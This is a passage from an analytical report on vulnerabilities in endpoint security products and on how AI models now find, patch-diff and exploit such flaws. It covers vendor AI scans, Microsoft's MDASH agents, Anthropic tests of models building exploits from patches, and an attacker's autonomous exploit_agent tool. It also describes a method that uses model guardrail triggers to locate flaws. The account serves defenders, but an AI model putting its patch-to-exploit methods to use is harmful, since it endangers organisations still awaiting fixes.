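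Microsoft also criticised the researcher for publishing without coordination and warned that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep pursuing cases against people who put customers at risk. Many in the security industry took this as a threat against researchers and objected. Microsoft then said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, TechRadar reported. BlueHammer apparently began as a private report to Microsoft, which the researcher said the company mishandled. If that is right, Microsoft had a chance to deal with the first flaw before the exploit became public.

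### Clean-up functions again

Like FalconFlank, two of the early Defender exploits abused clean-up functions, as Expert Insights noted. BlueHammer exploited a race condition in how Defender handles threats, and RedSun took over Defender's file-restoration process. RoguePlanet is a fourth example because, according to Xakep, it made Defender's quarantine overwrite system files.

In each case, a less privileged program could influence which file the product changed, or what it put there. Yair's 2022 tools and the quarantine race in ClamAV relied on the same weakness. The mistake has appeared in products from several vendors over at least four years, so one team's carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

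PrettyPrague and ShieldBreak, from the same series, don't fit this pattern. PrettyPrague targeted Avast's sandbox, and ShieldBreak changed a file while Defender was scanning it, before the clean-up stage. Both still depended on privileged code handling something an attacker controlled.

None of the reports on the series says that the researcher used AI to find the flaws, but that doesn't rule it out. One person with detailed knowledge of Defender could have produced the exploits without AI, especially since some were variations on earlier ones, although the steady stream over seven months might suggest its use. The exploits therefore can't be counted as flaws that AI found, but they are strong evidence that current endpoint products contain serious flaws of a known type.

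### Who published Exploitarium

Infosecurity Magazine's story about FalconFlank said that Nightmare Eclipse had also published Exploitarium, a collection of more than 30 exploits for open-source software. Exploitarium's publisher claimed to have used AI. If Exploitarium and the series of endpoint exploits came from the same person, it would be reasonable to suspect that AI had helped with the endpoint exploits too.

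The magazine's own earlier reporting contradicts this. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, Poireault (2026) interviewed the person behind the collection, who used the name "bikini". Bikini first published it on 27 June and said that OpenAI's models and tools had automated the whole fuzzing process. Bikini hadn't warned the software's maintainers and explained that people learn more from exploits that work on current software, which is a different motive from protesting against Microsoft.

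The July interview is the better source because Poireault spoke to the publisher directly, while the September story mentions the link only in passing and gives no evidence. Other outlets' counts also suggest two people. In August, TechRadar called ShieldBreak Nightmare Eclipse's tenth zero-day, and in September, Xakep called ShieldCrash the eleventh exploit. Both counts would have exceeded 40 if they had included Exploitarium.

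If bikini's account of the method is accurate, Exploitarium suggests that someone using commercial models can produce many exploits quickly. At least 12 of the flaws later received CVEs. A security analyst told Poireault that another, in the networking library libssh2, was already under attack by early July. But the targets Poireault names, including the Linux kernel, 7-Zip and the VLC media player, are all open-source projects, and none is an endpoint security product.

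## What vendors found in their own code

In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft both reported that AI had helped them find serious flaws in their own source code. None of the flaws they listed was in an endpoint sensor. The reports also don't show how much access to the source code helped, because neither company published results from the same search without it.

### Palo Alto Networks' scan

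On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks announced the results of its first full scan of more than 130 products. It had been testing Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. That month's advisories covered 75 issues, which the company grouped into 26 CVEs. It credited AI with most of the findings.

Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that his staff had spent a "tremendous amount of time" building a scanning harness, the software that connects a model to the code and supplies context and limits. About 30% of the flaws the models reported were false positives, though the rate varied widely with the context they had. Klarich thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws. In several cases, the models combined multiple flaws into one high-severity flaw, when the company might not have disclosed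 them individually.

Axios reported a more than sevenfold increase by comparing the 75 issues with the five to ten vulnerabilities Palo Alto Networks usually finds and discloses in a month. The company itself compared 26 CVEs with its usual figure of under five, an increase of at least fivefold. Both comparisons are reasonable. Comparing 75 issues with five CVEs would give a fifteenfold increase, but issues and CVEs are different units.

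Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), a notice to its Japanese partners, lists 23 CVEs, three fewer than announced, and a bulletin about Chromium, the open-source code inside its browser. Davi Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin also counted 23 and could not find out what had happened to the missing three. He noticed that three of the 23 were in a product line acquired with CyberArk, although the announcement said the total excluded CyberArk. Without those, the total is 20, still at least four times the usual number.

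A bigger problem with all these comparisons is that a first full scan can find flaws that accumulated over years, while an ordinary month's total covers only those that happened to come up that month. Later months are a better guide to the lasting effect.

| Monthly advisories, 2026 | CVEs | In the Cortex XDR sensor |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3 | 1 |
| May | 23 | 0 |
| July | 13 | 0 |
| September | 9 | 0 |
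| October | 12 | 0 |

The April figure comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the July figure from the security company Smarttech247, and the last two from Palo Alto Networks' own list. They exclude the Chromium bulletins and two emergency advisories in late October about flaws in other people's code. The CVE numbers suggest around ten in June and a dozen in August.

The company had told its Japanese partners to expect roughly as many advisories every month as in May. The number fell by about half, but stayed well above the old level. That would make sense if the first scan had cleared a backlog and later scans were finding what was left. But outsiders were also reporting flaws, some of them probably using AI, so the later totals don't measure the company's scanning alone.

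### Nothing in the Cortex XDR sensor

None of May's CVEs was in the sensor. The closest was a low-severity flaw in Broker VM, a virtual machine that relays data between a customer's network and the Cortex cloud service. Only an administrator could have exploited the flaw.

The sensor did have two CVEs earlier in the year, before the scan's results came out. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0230 Cortex XDR Agent* describes a medium-severity flaw that let a local administrator disable the sensor on Mac. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0232* (2026) covers a flaw reported by an outside researcher that had the same effect on Windows. Neither flaw gave an attacker new rights, but an intruder who already has administrator rights has good reason to disable the sensor.

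Other Palo Alto software on customers' computers did worse. Seven of the 23 CVEs in May were in the GlobalProtect app and Prisma Access Agent, two programs that connect a laptop to its company's network. One of the seven, which the company's own researchers found, let an ordinary user become SYSTEM on Windows or root on Mac and Linux. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0246 Prisma Access Agent* (2026) classes it as missing authorization, meaning privileged code didn't check whether the user was allowed to do what they asked. A sensor's services could easily contain the same mistake.

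The scan didn't find everything in these programs. In August the company fixed another privilege escalation flaw in Prisma Access Agent and credited only outside researchers, from the insurer State Farm and the Thai technology company KBTG. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0294 Prisma Access Agent* (2026) lists versions 24.0 to 26.2.2 as affected, so the flaw was almost certainly in the code during the spring scan. The program looked for a component in a place where it shouldn't have, an old and well-understood kind of error. Smarttech247 (2026) lists no critical flaws in the August batch, and the sensor isn't among the affected products.

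The sensor's clean record is hard to interpret. Its code may simply be better. The company said it had scanned products on all three of its platforms, which should include Cortex, but it didn't publish a list. The company might also have fixed some flaws without publishing a CVE. The Windows flaw in April is slight evidence against that, since it got a CVE even though some versions needed only a content update. Outsiders may also examine the sensor less, perhaps because a VPN program is easier to get.

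### Would older tools have found the same flaws?

Ottenheimer's complaint that static analysers have long caught such flaws seems right for roughly half of the May batch, judging by the advisories' titles. That half includes buffer overflows, commands or database queries injected through user input, and failures to check a certificate. An analyser can look for all of these with little information about what the program is for.

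At least five other flaws are failures to check who someone is or what they are allowed to do, and these fit his description less well. In one, the firewall's VPN login trusted a cookie without properly checking that it was genuine. To spot this, a reviewer has to know that the cookie stands in for a password. Analysers have rules for some errors of this type, but this is where Bajaj and colleagues found older tools weakest. The advisories don't show which flaws the models found, so it's unclear whether AI found any of these five.

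Ottenheimer also points out that nine of the entries needed special conditions, such as an administrator's login or a particular configuration. Some of those conditions are less reassuring than they sound. Two of the nine are privilege escalations that require access to the machine, which an intruder who has just got in already has. Another, CVE-2026-0265, let an attacker bypass the login when a customer used Palo Alto's cloud authentication service. Ottenheimer described the condition as having that service on an exposed management interface, a setup Palo Alto had long advised against.

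Rapid7's *CVE-2026-0265* (2026) calls the vulnerable configuration common, though not the default. Harsh Jaiswal of Hacktron AI, who reported the flaw, publicly disputed Palo Alto's rating. His team said it had used the flaw to get past the login on several companies' VPN portals, which are meant to face the internet. Palo Alto rated the flaw high at worst, but its email to customers listed it as low, the rating that applies to login pages other than the management interface. Rapid7 told affected customers to patch on an emergency basis.

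Palo Alto Networks' own researchers found the cookie flaw, which the company first rated medium. The company's updated *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* rates it high and reports limited attempts to exploit it on unpatched firewalls.

Even if Ottenheimer is right that an analyser could have caught most of the batch, the flaws were still there in 2026. Perhaps the company hadn't run such tools on this code, or perhaps the tools had flagged the flaws and nobody picked them out from the false alarms. Either way, the scan got real flaws fixed, which helps customers even if it shows no great leap in capability. To test whether there was such a leap, someone would have to run a good static analyser on the code as it stood in April and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues could make a similar comparison with fuzzers after DARPA's competition because the programs were open source, but only Palo Alto can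 run the test on this code.

Ottenheimer's last piece of evidence is CVE-2026-0300, the flaw that attackers were already using. The first recorded attempt to exploit it came on 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos, and the company disclosed the flaw on 5 May. He concludes that the AI scanner missed it. That may be right, but the scanner could also have reached that code only after the attackers did.

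### How Microsoft's MDASH works

Microsoft announced MDASH a day before Palo Alto published its results. The system first indexes the source code and works out where an attacker could reach it. Auditor agents then look for possible flaws, and a second group of agents argues for and against each one. The system merges duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw. It uses several models, and gives a possible flaw more weight if one model flags it and another can't refute it.

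Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample driver that the company uses when interviewing security researchers. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in the driver, with no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. However, planted flaws may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and a mature product would have far fewer flaws in the same amount of code.

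The company also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 27 of 28 past flaws in the component that handles log files and all seven in the main networking driver. The models could have already learned about these flaws from public descriptions or analyses of the patches. Microsoft doesn't report how many false alarms the system raised in these tests, and it cautions that the results don't predict how many future flaws the system will catch.

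The 16 new vulnerabilities are therefore better evidence. Microsoft describes two of them in detail. In the first, the networking driver signaled to Windows that it had finished with a block of memory and then used it again. Other parts of Windows could free the block in between. The two steps were far enough apart in the code that neither looked wrong by itself, but elsewhere the code performed the same operation with the steps in the right order.

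In the second, a service copied a record that contained the address of a block of memory, but it didn't copy the block itself. Both records then seemed to own the same memory, and the service later freed it twice. The relevant code was spread over six files. Code in one of those files also did the same kind of copy correctly, which was the best evidence that the other copy was a mistake.

Source code probably helps a good deal with flaws like these. An agent can also compare distant functions in a binary, but without the original names it has more trouble telling that two pieces of code are supposed to do the same job. Microsoft concludes instead that its system of many agents finds what a single model misses. It gives no results from a single model on the same code, so readers have to take this partly on trust.

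None of the 16 vulnerabilities was in Defender. Ten were in the main networking driver and two in a service that sets up encrypted connections. The other four were in the Telnet program and the components that handle web traffic, network logins and internet address lookups. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention a scan of Defender. Nightmare Eclipse published RoguePlanet the following month and ShieldBreak in August, so if Microsoft scanned Defender that spring, it either missed the underlying problems or hadn't fixed them in time.

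Microsoft's later totals don't help much either. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that the company fixed a record 1,407 CVEs in October, 78 of them critical. That total covers all of Microsoft's products and doesn't separate the flaws AI found from the rest. Outside researchers now have strong models too, so Microsoft may not have found all of the AI-discovered flaws itself.

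### Trend Micro and CrowdStrike

Trend Micro makes Apex One, one of the products Yair turned into a wiper. The company has an AI system called ÆSIR for finding flaws. Its MIMIR component tracks newly published vulnerabilities and attacks, and its FENRIR component searches source code for similar weaknesses. People choose the targets, check each candidate flaw and handle the reports.

Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* reports 21 CVEs since mid-2025, but its list of 21 repeats two CVE numbers, so it contains 19 distinct CVEs. None is in a Trend Micro product, and most are in AI software from NVIDIA and Tencent.

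The most useful part for endpoint vendors is Trend Micro's check of NVIDIA's patches to its robotics software, Isaac GR00T. FENRIR had flagged two weaknesses there in May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes in August. Trend Micro's researchers studied the fixes, suspected they were incomplete, and had FENRIR check the new code. They found a way around both fixes, and NVIDIA closed it in November. Trend Micro credits its researchers' understanding of the patches as much as the AI. A similar check might have helped Microsoft with the RoguePlanet fix.

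CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) proposes a more unusual way to find flaws, called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. AI companies build guardrails into their models to stop them from helping attackers. When a guardrail intervenes, defenders can treat that as a sign of a possible flaw and investigate it.

This could be a low-effort way to decide where to look first. But harmless code that resembles something dangerous can also trigger a guardrail, so someone would still have to confirm each flaw. There appears to be no public account of CrowdStrike using the method on its own Falcon sensor.

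Netskope is the clearest public case of a vendor using AI to find flaws in its own endpoint software. Other vendors may well be doing the same privately, since finding these flaws helps them and they gain little by publicizing the results.

### How to measure what source code adds

Palo Alto Networks published three CVEs in April and 23 in May. It had the same access to its source code in both months, so source access can't explain the increase. The models and the amount of work the company put in changed, and it began using a new harness, all at about the same time. A vendor could have published a similar number by assigning a large team of people to review every product at once, though that would have cost far more.

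Palo Alto rated three of May's flaws high, and its advisories show that outsiders had also reported two of the three flaws its own researchers found. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0265 PAN-OS* credits Jaiswal alongside the internal teams, and Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0264* credits an unnamed external reporter. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0263*, which covers a flaw in setting up VPN connections, credits only internal researchers. In June, Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0273* again credited both an outsider, the payments company Visa, and two internal reporters.

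The outsiders presumably didn't have the source code, so at least some serious flaws could be found without it. Source access may still have helped the company find its flaws faster or with less skilled people, and the flaws found only internally might have been much harder to find from outside. It is also unclear from the credits whether the outsiders used AI.

A proper comparison of the same agent with and without the source code would also need the same product version, budget and tests for deciding which findings were real. It would need several runs of each kind, because luck affected DeepBinary's results so much. The difference in confirmed flaws would then be a fair estimate of how much the source code helps.

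The vendor could measure the effect of better models by using a model from a year earlier with the same source code and budget, and the effect of effort by doubling the budget with the same model. These effects probably interact, because a stronger model should depend less on the names and comments in the source. A result from May 2026 might therefore already be out of date.

The experimenters would also have to count the flaws each agent finds separately from the flaws it proves. An agent with only the binary can't rebuild the product with a sanitizer, so it might suspect just as many real flaws but prove fewer of them. The vendor would still have an advantage, but a smaller one than the confirmed totals suggested, because an attacker needs only one working flaw.

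DeepBinary covered part of this by removing symbols and then the decompiler, but it had no run with source code. Microsoft could fill that gap with little effort by compiling the StorageDrive driver and having MDASH's agents search the binary. StorageDrive is private, and Microsoft knows where all 21 planted flaws are. Outsiders could try the same with ClamAV, which has the advantage of being a real antivirus engine. But ClamAV's source code has been public for more than twenty years, and a model may have memorized enough of it in training that removing the source makes little difference.

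## Whether fixes arrive before attacks

Whether a fix arrives before attacks depends mostly on who learns of the flaw first. When researchers such as Ormandy and Yair reported flaws in endpoint products privately, vendors generally released fixes before anyone saw an attack. When someone published an exploit first, or attackers found the flaw themselves, attacks could begin before a fix was ready. No public evidence links AI to the attacks on endpoint products seen so far. AI has its clearest effect after a fix is released, because models can now use the fix to identify the flaw within hours, while some customers still haven't installed it.

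### From a report to a protected machine

As Elze noted, a vendor has to assess a flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it in stages. The first step, triage, means reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and checking whether the company already knows about it. The fix should cover every place where the same mistake occurs, but Microsoft's fix for RoguePlanet apparently missed some. Even after its release, a fix protects only the machines that are running it.

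Writing the fix may take up only a small part of the time between the report of a flaw and the release of a patch. After learning of the three flaws Claude found, ClamAV's maintainers took 28 days to produce patches and another 55 days to release them. A model that writes patches could have shortened only the first period.

An attacker who finds a new flaw can skip most of these steps. The exploit only has to work on the victim's version of the product, and a few crashes may not matter. An attacker who waits for the fix and studies it starts later, but only has to finish before the staged release reaches the victim and the fix is installed. Releasing in stages protects customers from a repeat of CrowdStrike's 2024 failure, but it also lets anyone in the first group study the fix while everyone else waits for it.

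### Endpoint flaws in real intrusions

In April 2026, the security company Huntress investigated an intrusion in which someone tried three of Nightmare Eclipse's Defender exploits. According to Huntress (2026), the intruder got in with stolen VPN credentials and then ran BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend. All three failed, which Huntress attributed to the intruder's mistakes.

Attackers used all three Microsoft Defender zero-days before Microsoft fixed them. BlueHammer was published on 3 April and Microsoft fixed it on 14 April, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026). Huntress had seen attackers using it since 10 April, The Hacker News (2026) reported. RedSun and UnDefend were published on 16 April, and Huntress saw both in use the same day.

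Fixes for those two took about a month. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft security advisory (AV26-489)* (2026) dates Microsoft's announcements to 18 and 19 May. The updates installed automatically, so some machines may have had them before the announcements.

On 20 May, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal civilian agencies must fix catalogued flaws by a set date, in this case 3 June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft confirms two major Defender security issues*. One flaw could give an attacker SYSTEM rights. The other could stop Defender from working properly, and The Hacker News reported that UnDefend effectively blocked updates to its malware definitions. Blocking updates could also keep out security fixes, which vendors often send through the same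 channels.

A day later, on 21 May, CISA listed a flaw in Trend Micro's Apex One and gave agencies until 4 June to address it, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. The flaw was in the server that some customers run themselves to manage their sensors, and it could let an attacker send those sensors malicious code. The attacker already needed administrator credentials for the server, so the flaw could not be used to break in, but it could extend their control from the server to every machine it managed.

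Trend Micro had seen at least one attempt to exploit a flaw in Apex One, according to Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)*. The company's incident responders reported the flaw, presumably after finding it while investigating an attack. If so, the attacker knew about it before Trend Micro did.

These cases confirm that attackers target endpoint products, but they give little evidence of how often. CISA's bulletin doesn't include the number of victims, and Trend Micro's "at least one" could mean exactly one.

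Attackers also have simpler ways to disable a security product. In the same monthly review, Huntress described adware that quietly installed a program to shut down antivirus products from Malwarebytes, Kaspersky, ESET and others. The program ran as SYSTEM, so it already had the rights it needed. When Huntress took over an internet address that the adware contacted, 23,565 infected machines in 124 countries connected to it. This fits the sceptics' argument fairly well, because an attacker who can shut down an antivirus this way has little need for a zero-day in it.

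### A criminal zero-day probably built with AI

The best-documented case of criminals using AI on a new flaw involved a popular open-source, web-based administration tool rather than an endpoint security product. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a zero-day exploit that let someone with a valid password skip the tool's second login step. Google called it the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that it believed AI had helped develop.

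Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It based this on the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The style is good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

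The flaw was a logic error, in which a developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules. Google thinks models are getting good at spotting such contradictions because they can infer what the developer intended. This matters for endpoint products because, if Google is right about how the flaw was found, models may be better at finding mistakes like the ones in clean-up functions than the ClamAV results suggested.

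The criminals had planned to use the exploit on many targets at once. Google told the vendor, which released a patch, and Google believes this may have stopped the campaign before it began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' own mistakes had probably also interfered with their plan. Defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they can't easily keep a zero-day secret for long. Their best option is to use it quickly and widely, so a vendor may get very little warning.

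### How a fix reveals the flaw

As Elze pointed out, attackers can compare a new version of a product with the old one, and the parts that changed usually point to the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* says attackers find AI especially useful for finding n-days, which are flaws that the vendor has already fixed but some customers haven't patched. A model can concentrate on the changes and the vendor's notes about them, whereas it may have to search an entire program to find a zero-day.

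AI models can work out a flaw from its fix even when the source code is private. Anthropic gave six Claude models the fixes for 21 privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel. The models had the machine code, Microsoft's symbols, decompiled code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's public descriptions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, Mythos Preview worked out 18 of the flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200. It was the only model to gain SYSTEM rights, which it did in eight cases. Two weaker models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, still worked out 15 and 13 flaws respectively. By comparison, Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

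A fix for a sensor would probably take more work to analyze, because most endpoint vendors don't publish symbols, which give clues about what each function does. But a model reading a fix has only a few changed functions to examine, so missing symbols should matter less than they did in DeepBinary, where GPT-6 Sol had to search whole drivers.

Open-source products face an added risk because a fix may appear in the public code before customers can install it. Anthropic also tested its models on 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had a working exploit within an hour of one fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the Firefox version with the fix. An open-source antivirus engine such as ClamAV would face the same risk if its maintainers published patches well ahead of a release.

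By November, Google had found an attacker doing something similar without a person directing each step. Google found a tool called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, on a server the attacker had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the tool compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims. A note in the tool's settings described it as a pilot. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google didn't show that every exploit worked or that every intrusion was fully automatic.

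An earlier campaign better shows how large such attacks can be. In August 2026, PaperCut, a maker of printer management software, published a security advisory. Four days later, an attacker began building exploits and broke into a first victim within four hours of starting. GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks, counted 395 affected organisations in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 of them. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the attacker used language models to test known flaws and list targets.

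Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders find with AI before everyone has installed a fix. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Huntress had tracked attacks on the flaw since February and was still finding new victims in April. On 15 April, 78 businesses were isolated after an account at their IT service provider was compromised.

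Attackers sometimes try to exploit privately reported flaws before a fix is released. *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, in The Costa Rica News, reports that in October someone tried to exploit newly found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, four days before the official patch. A researcher had found the flaws with the help of AI. The attacker may have picked up early signs of the fix or found the flaws independently.

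Releasing a fix makes things worse for a while for customers who delay installing it, because the flaw is still on their machines and many more people can now find it. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited by The Costa Rica News, the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. Endpoint products should be patched much faster, since many update themselves. The customers most at risk are those who hold updates back, have machines that are often offline, or run their own management servers, as the affected Apex One customers did.

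### Testing Palo Alto Networks' forecast

Palo Alto Networks warned organisations in May that they had three to five months before AI-made exploits would start to become normal. That period had ended by mid-October. Axios reported a stronger claim than the one in the company's guide, that attackers would broadly gain the abilities of frontier cyber models.

The guide's version looks roughly right. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI hacking tool, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. The PaperCut campaign also took place that month. In September, Hultquist said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers could be presumed to use AI "in some capacity". That includes uses such as phishing emails, but the change was still quick. As recently as March, Mandiant wrote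 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

The public evidence suggests that the version Axios reported was premature. The tools Google saw in November could find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, and they left traces that made them easier to catch. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Palo Alto's chief product officer had described a greater capability to Axios, saying that the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time in the company's tests. No public report describes attackers doing that routinely by October, though attackers with that ability would have good reason to hide it.

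Lack of access to good models probably didn't hold them back. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several frontier models. In 2026, Mandiant also handled several cases in which intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services, and the worst cost the victim $1 million. Nyffenegger argues that exploit sellers are stuck with weaker models because they need secrecy. A criminal attacking a web application through someone else's account has much less to lose by sending the application's code to an outside company.

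### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

The number of flaws that vendors and researchers report each month more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 new CVEs to 10,740, by Google's count. As with ClamAV, incomplete credits make it hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information, gave a much higher historical figure of 5% or 6% in an interview published as Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). He said there was no sign of an increase.

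The two figures probably measure different things. Google's figure covers flaws that were at most eight months old and that Google knew attackers had used. Daniel's is a long-run rate, and evidence of exploitation can take a long time to reach official lists. For example, five of the seven flaws in CISA's bulletin of 20 May had CVE numbers from 2008 to 2010.

Even if the share of CVEs that attackers exploit stays the same, attacks would rise when the number of CVEs doubles. At 5%, attackers would eventually exploit about 250 of January's CVEs and about 540 of August's. Google's own counts are lower but also rising. It recorded 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025, or about 11 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 18 a month.

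Zero-days account for less than half of that increase in exploitation. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2026 average was about 11 a month through August, up from about eight in 2025, but it would have been between nine and ten without August, which had 22. Google thinks most of the increase came from n-days, possibly because AI makes it easier to work out a vulnerability from its patch.

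An average rate also doesn't show how much flaws differ. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI found could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google largely attributes this to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive code, such as the boundaries between ordinary and privileged programs. Endpoint products have many such boundaries, so a vendor would be unwise to assume that attackers will exploit only one in 431 of its flaws.

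Vendors also have to work out which threats are real. After the PHP patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to check them all. Daniel described a similar problem with AI-found flaws, many of which turn out to be false or to affect software that nobody can reach from the internet. He told companies to expect less time for testing patches, since attackers now exploit new flaws within hours or days rather than months.

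## What vendors can change

A sandbox can contain a memory error in a parser, but it won't stop a service from deleting the wrong file. Vendors therefore need several kinds of change, most of which slow the product, weaken detection or take engineers' time. Evidence on how well these changes work is often limited because vendors seldom publish before-and-after results.

### Safer parsers

Ormandy wanted vendors to sandbox their parsers, so that an attacker who took one over would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Cisco's severity ratings for the July flaws in ClamAV give some idea of the benefit, since they are lower on Linux and Mac, where the scanner runs with fewer privileges.

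Sandboxing slows scanning a little, since the product has to pass each file into the sandbox and the result back out. The code outside must also treat that result as untrusted, because an attacker who controls the parser can report a malicious file as clean. A sandbox around the parser does little about flaws elsewhere in the product. Defender has offered one since 2018, but several of Nightmare Eclipse's exploits abused Defender's clean-up functions instead.

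Memory-safe languages such as Rust check every access to a buffer and prevent writes outside it. The potential gain is large, because memory errors accounted for all six ClamAV flaws with an AI credit and most of the parser bugs reported in DeepBinary. A failed check may still stop the program, so a malicious file could shut down the scanner, but an attacker couldn't use the error to run code.

Rewriting old code takes work. A vendor with dozens of parsers could start with the oldest unpackers, or remove those for formats that malware no longer uses. Removal takes less work, but the product would then miss any malware that still came in those formats.

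### Clean-up code with fewer rights

Neither remedy would have stopped Yair's file-deleting tools. To stop them, a product has to make sure that the file it deletes is the one it scanned. Some products defeated some of Yair's early attempts by keeping hold of the suspicious file, but he later succeeded by delaying the deletion, so the safeguard has to last until the file is gone.

A vendor can also limit the damage from a mistake. Windows lets a privileged service act temporarily with another account's rights. If a suspicious file is in an employee's folder, the service could delete it with that employee's rights, and an attempt to redirect the deletion to a system file would fail. Removing malware from protected folders would still require a routine with higher privileges, but the vendor could keep that routine small and check it closely. Clean-up would probably fail more often, and support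 staff would have more cases to handle.

### Moving work out of the kernel

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how much harm one bad memory read in a kernel driver can do. It hit less than 1% of Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026), but many belonged to companies that provide critical services. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars.

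A memory-safe language alone might not have prevented the outage. It would have caught the bad read, but Windows could still have crashed unless the programmers had also decided what the driver should do next. Microsoft responded to the outage by developing a platform that lets vendors do more of their work outside the kernel. It met endpoint vendors and government officials in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In June 2025 it was preparing a private preview of the platform for vendors, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

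In the platform that Microsoft's *What's next* describes, Microsoft's code does the work that needs the kernel and notifies the security product of activity. The product runs as an ordinary process and can block that activity. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources programs use. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover. A mistake like CrowdStrike's would then probably crash the security product and leave the computer running, though unprotected for a while.

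Adoption has barely begun. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to support the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft plans only a preview for Defender in the first quarter of that year. It is too early to tell whether the platform will reduce crashes or vulnerabilities.

Vendors that adopt the platform may also keep their kernel drivers. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, and IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that there is no general ban on kernel drivers. Microsoft has some leverage over how vendors release updates. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft vice-president Weston said vendors that fail the company's resiliency requirements can't be partners and lose access to its systems.

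A vendor that gave up its drivers would still have privileged services outside the kernel, with the same risk of logic errors. IlSoftware.it points out that a security process could also hang, slow the machine or apply a bad rule. It adds that vendors may lose some independence, because they will rely on a central component that Microsoft controls. Microsoft sells a competing product, and a flaw in the shared component could affect every vendor that uses it. DeepBinary showed that Microsoft's kernel code also has many flaws, but one shared component is easier to check thoroughly than a separate driver from each vendor.

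### How much secrecy still helps

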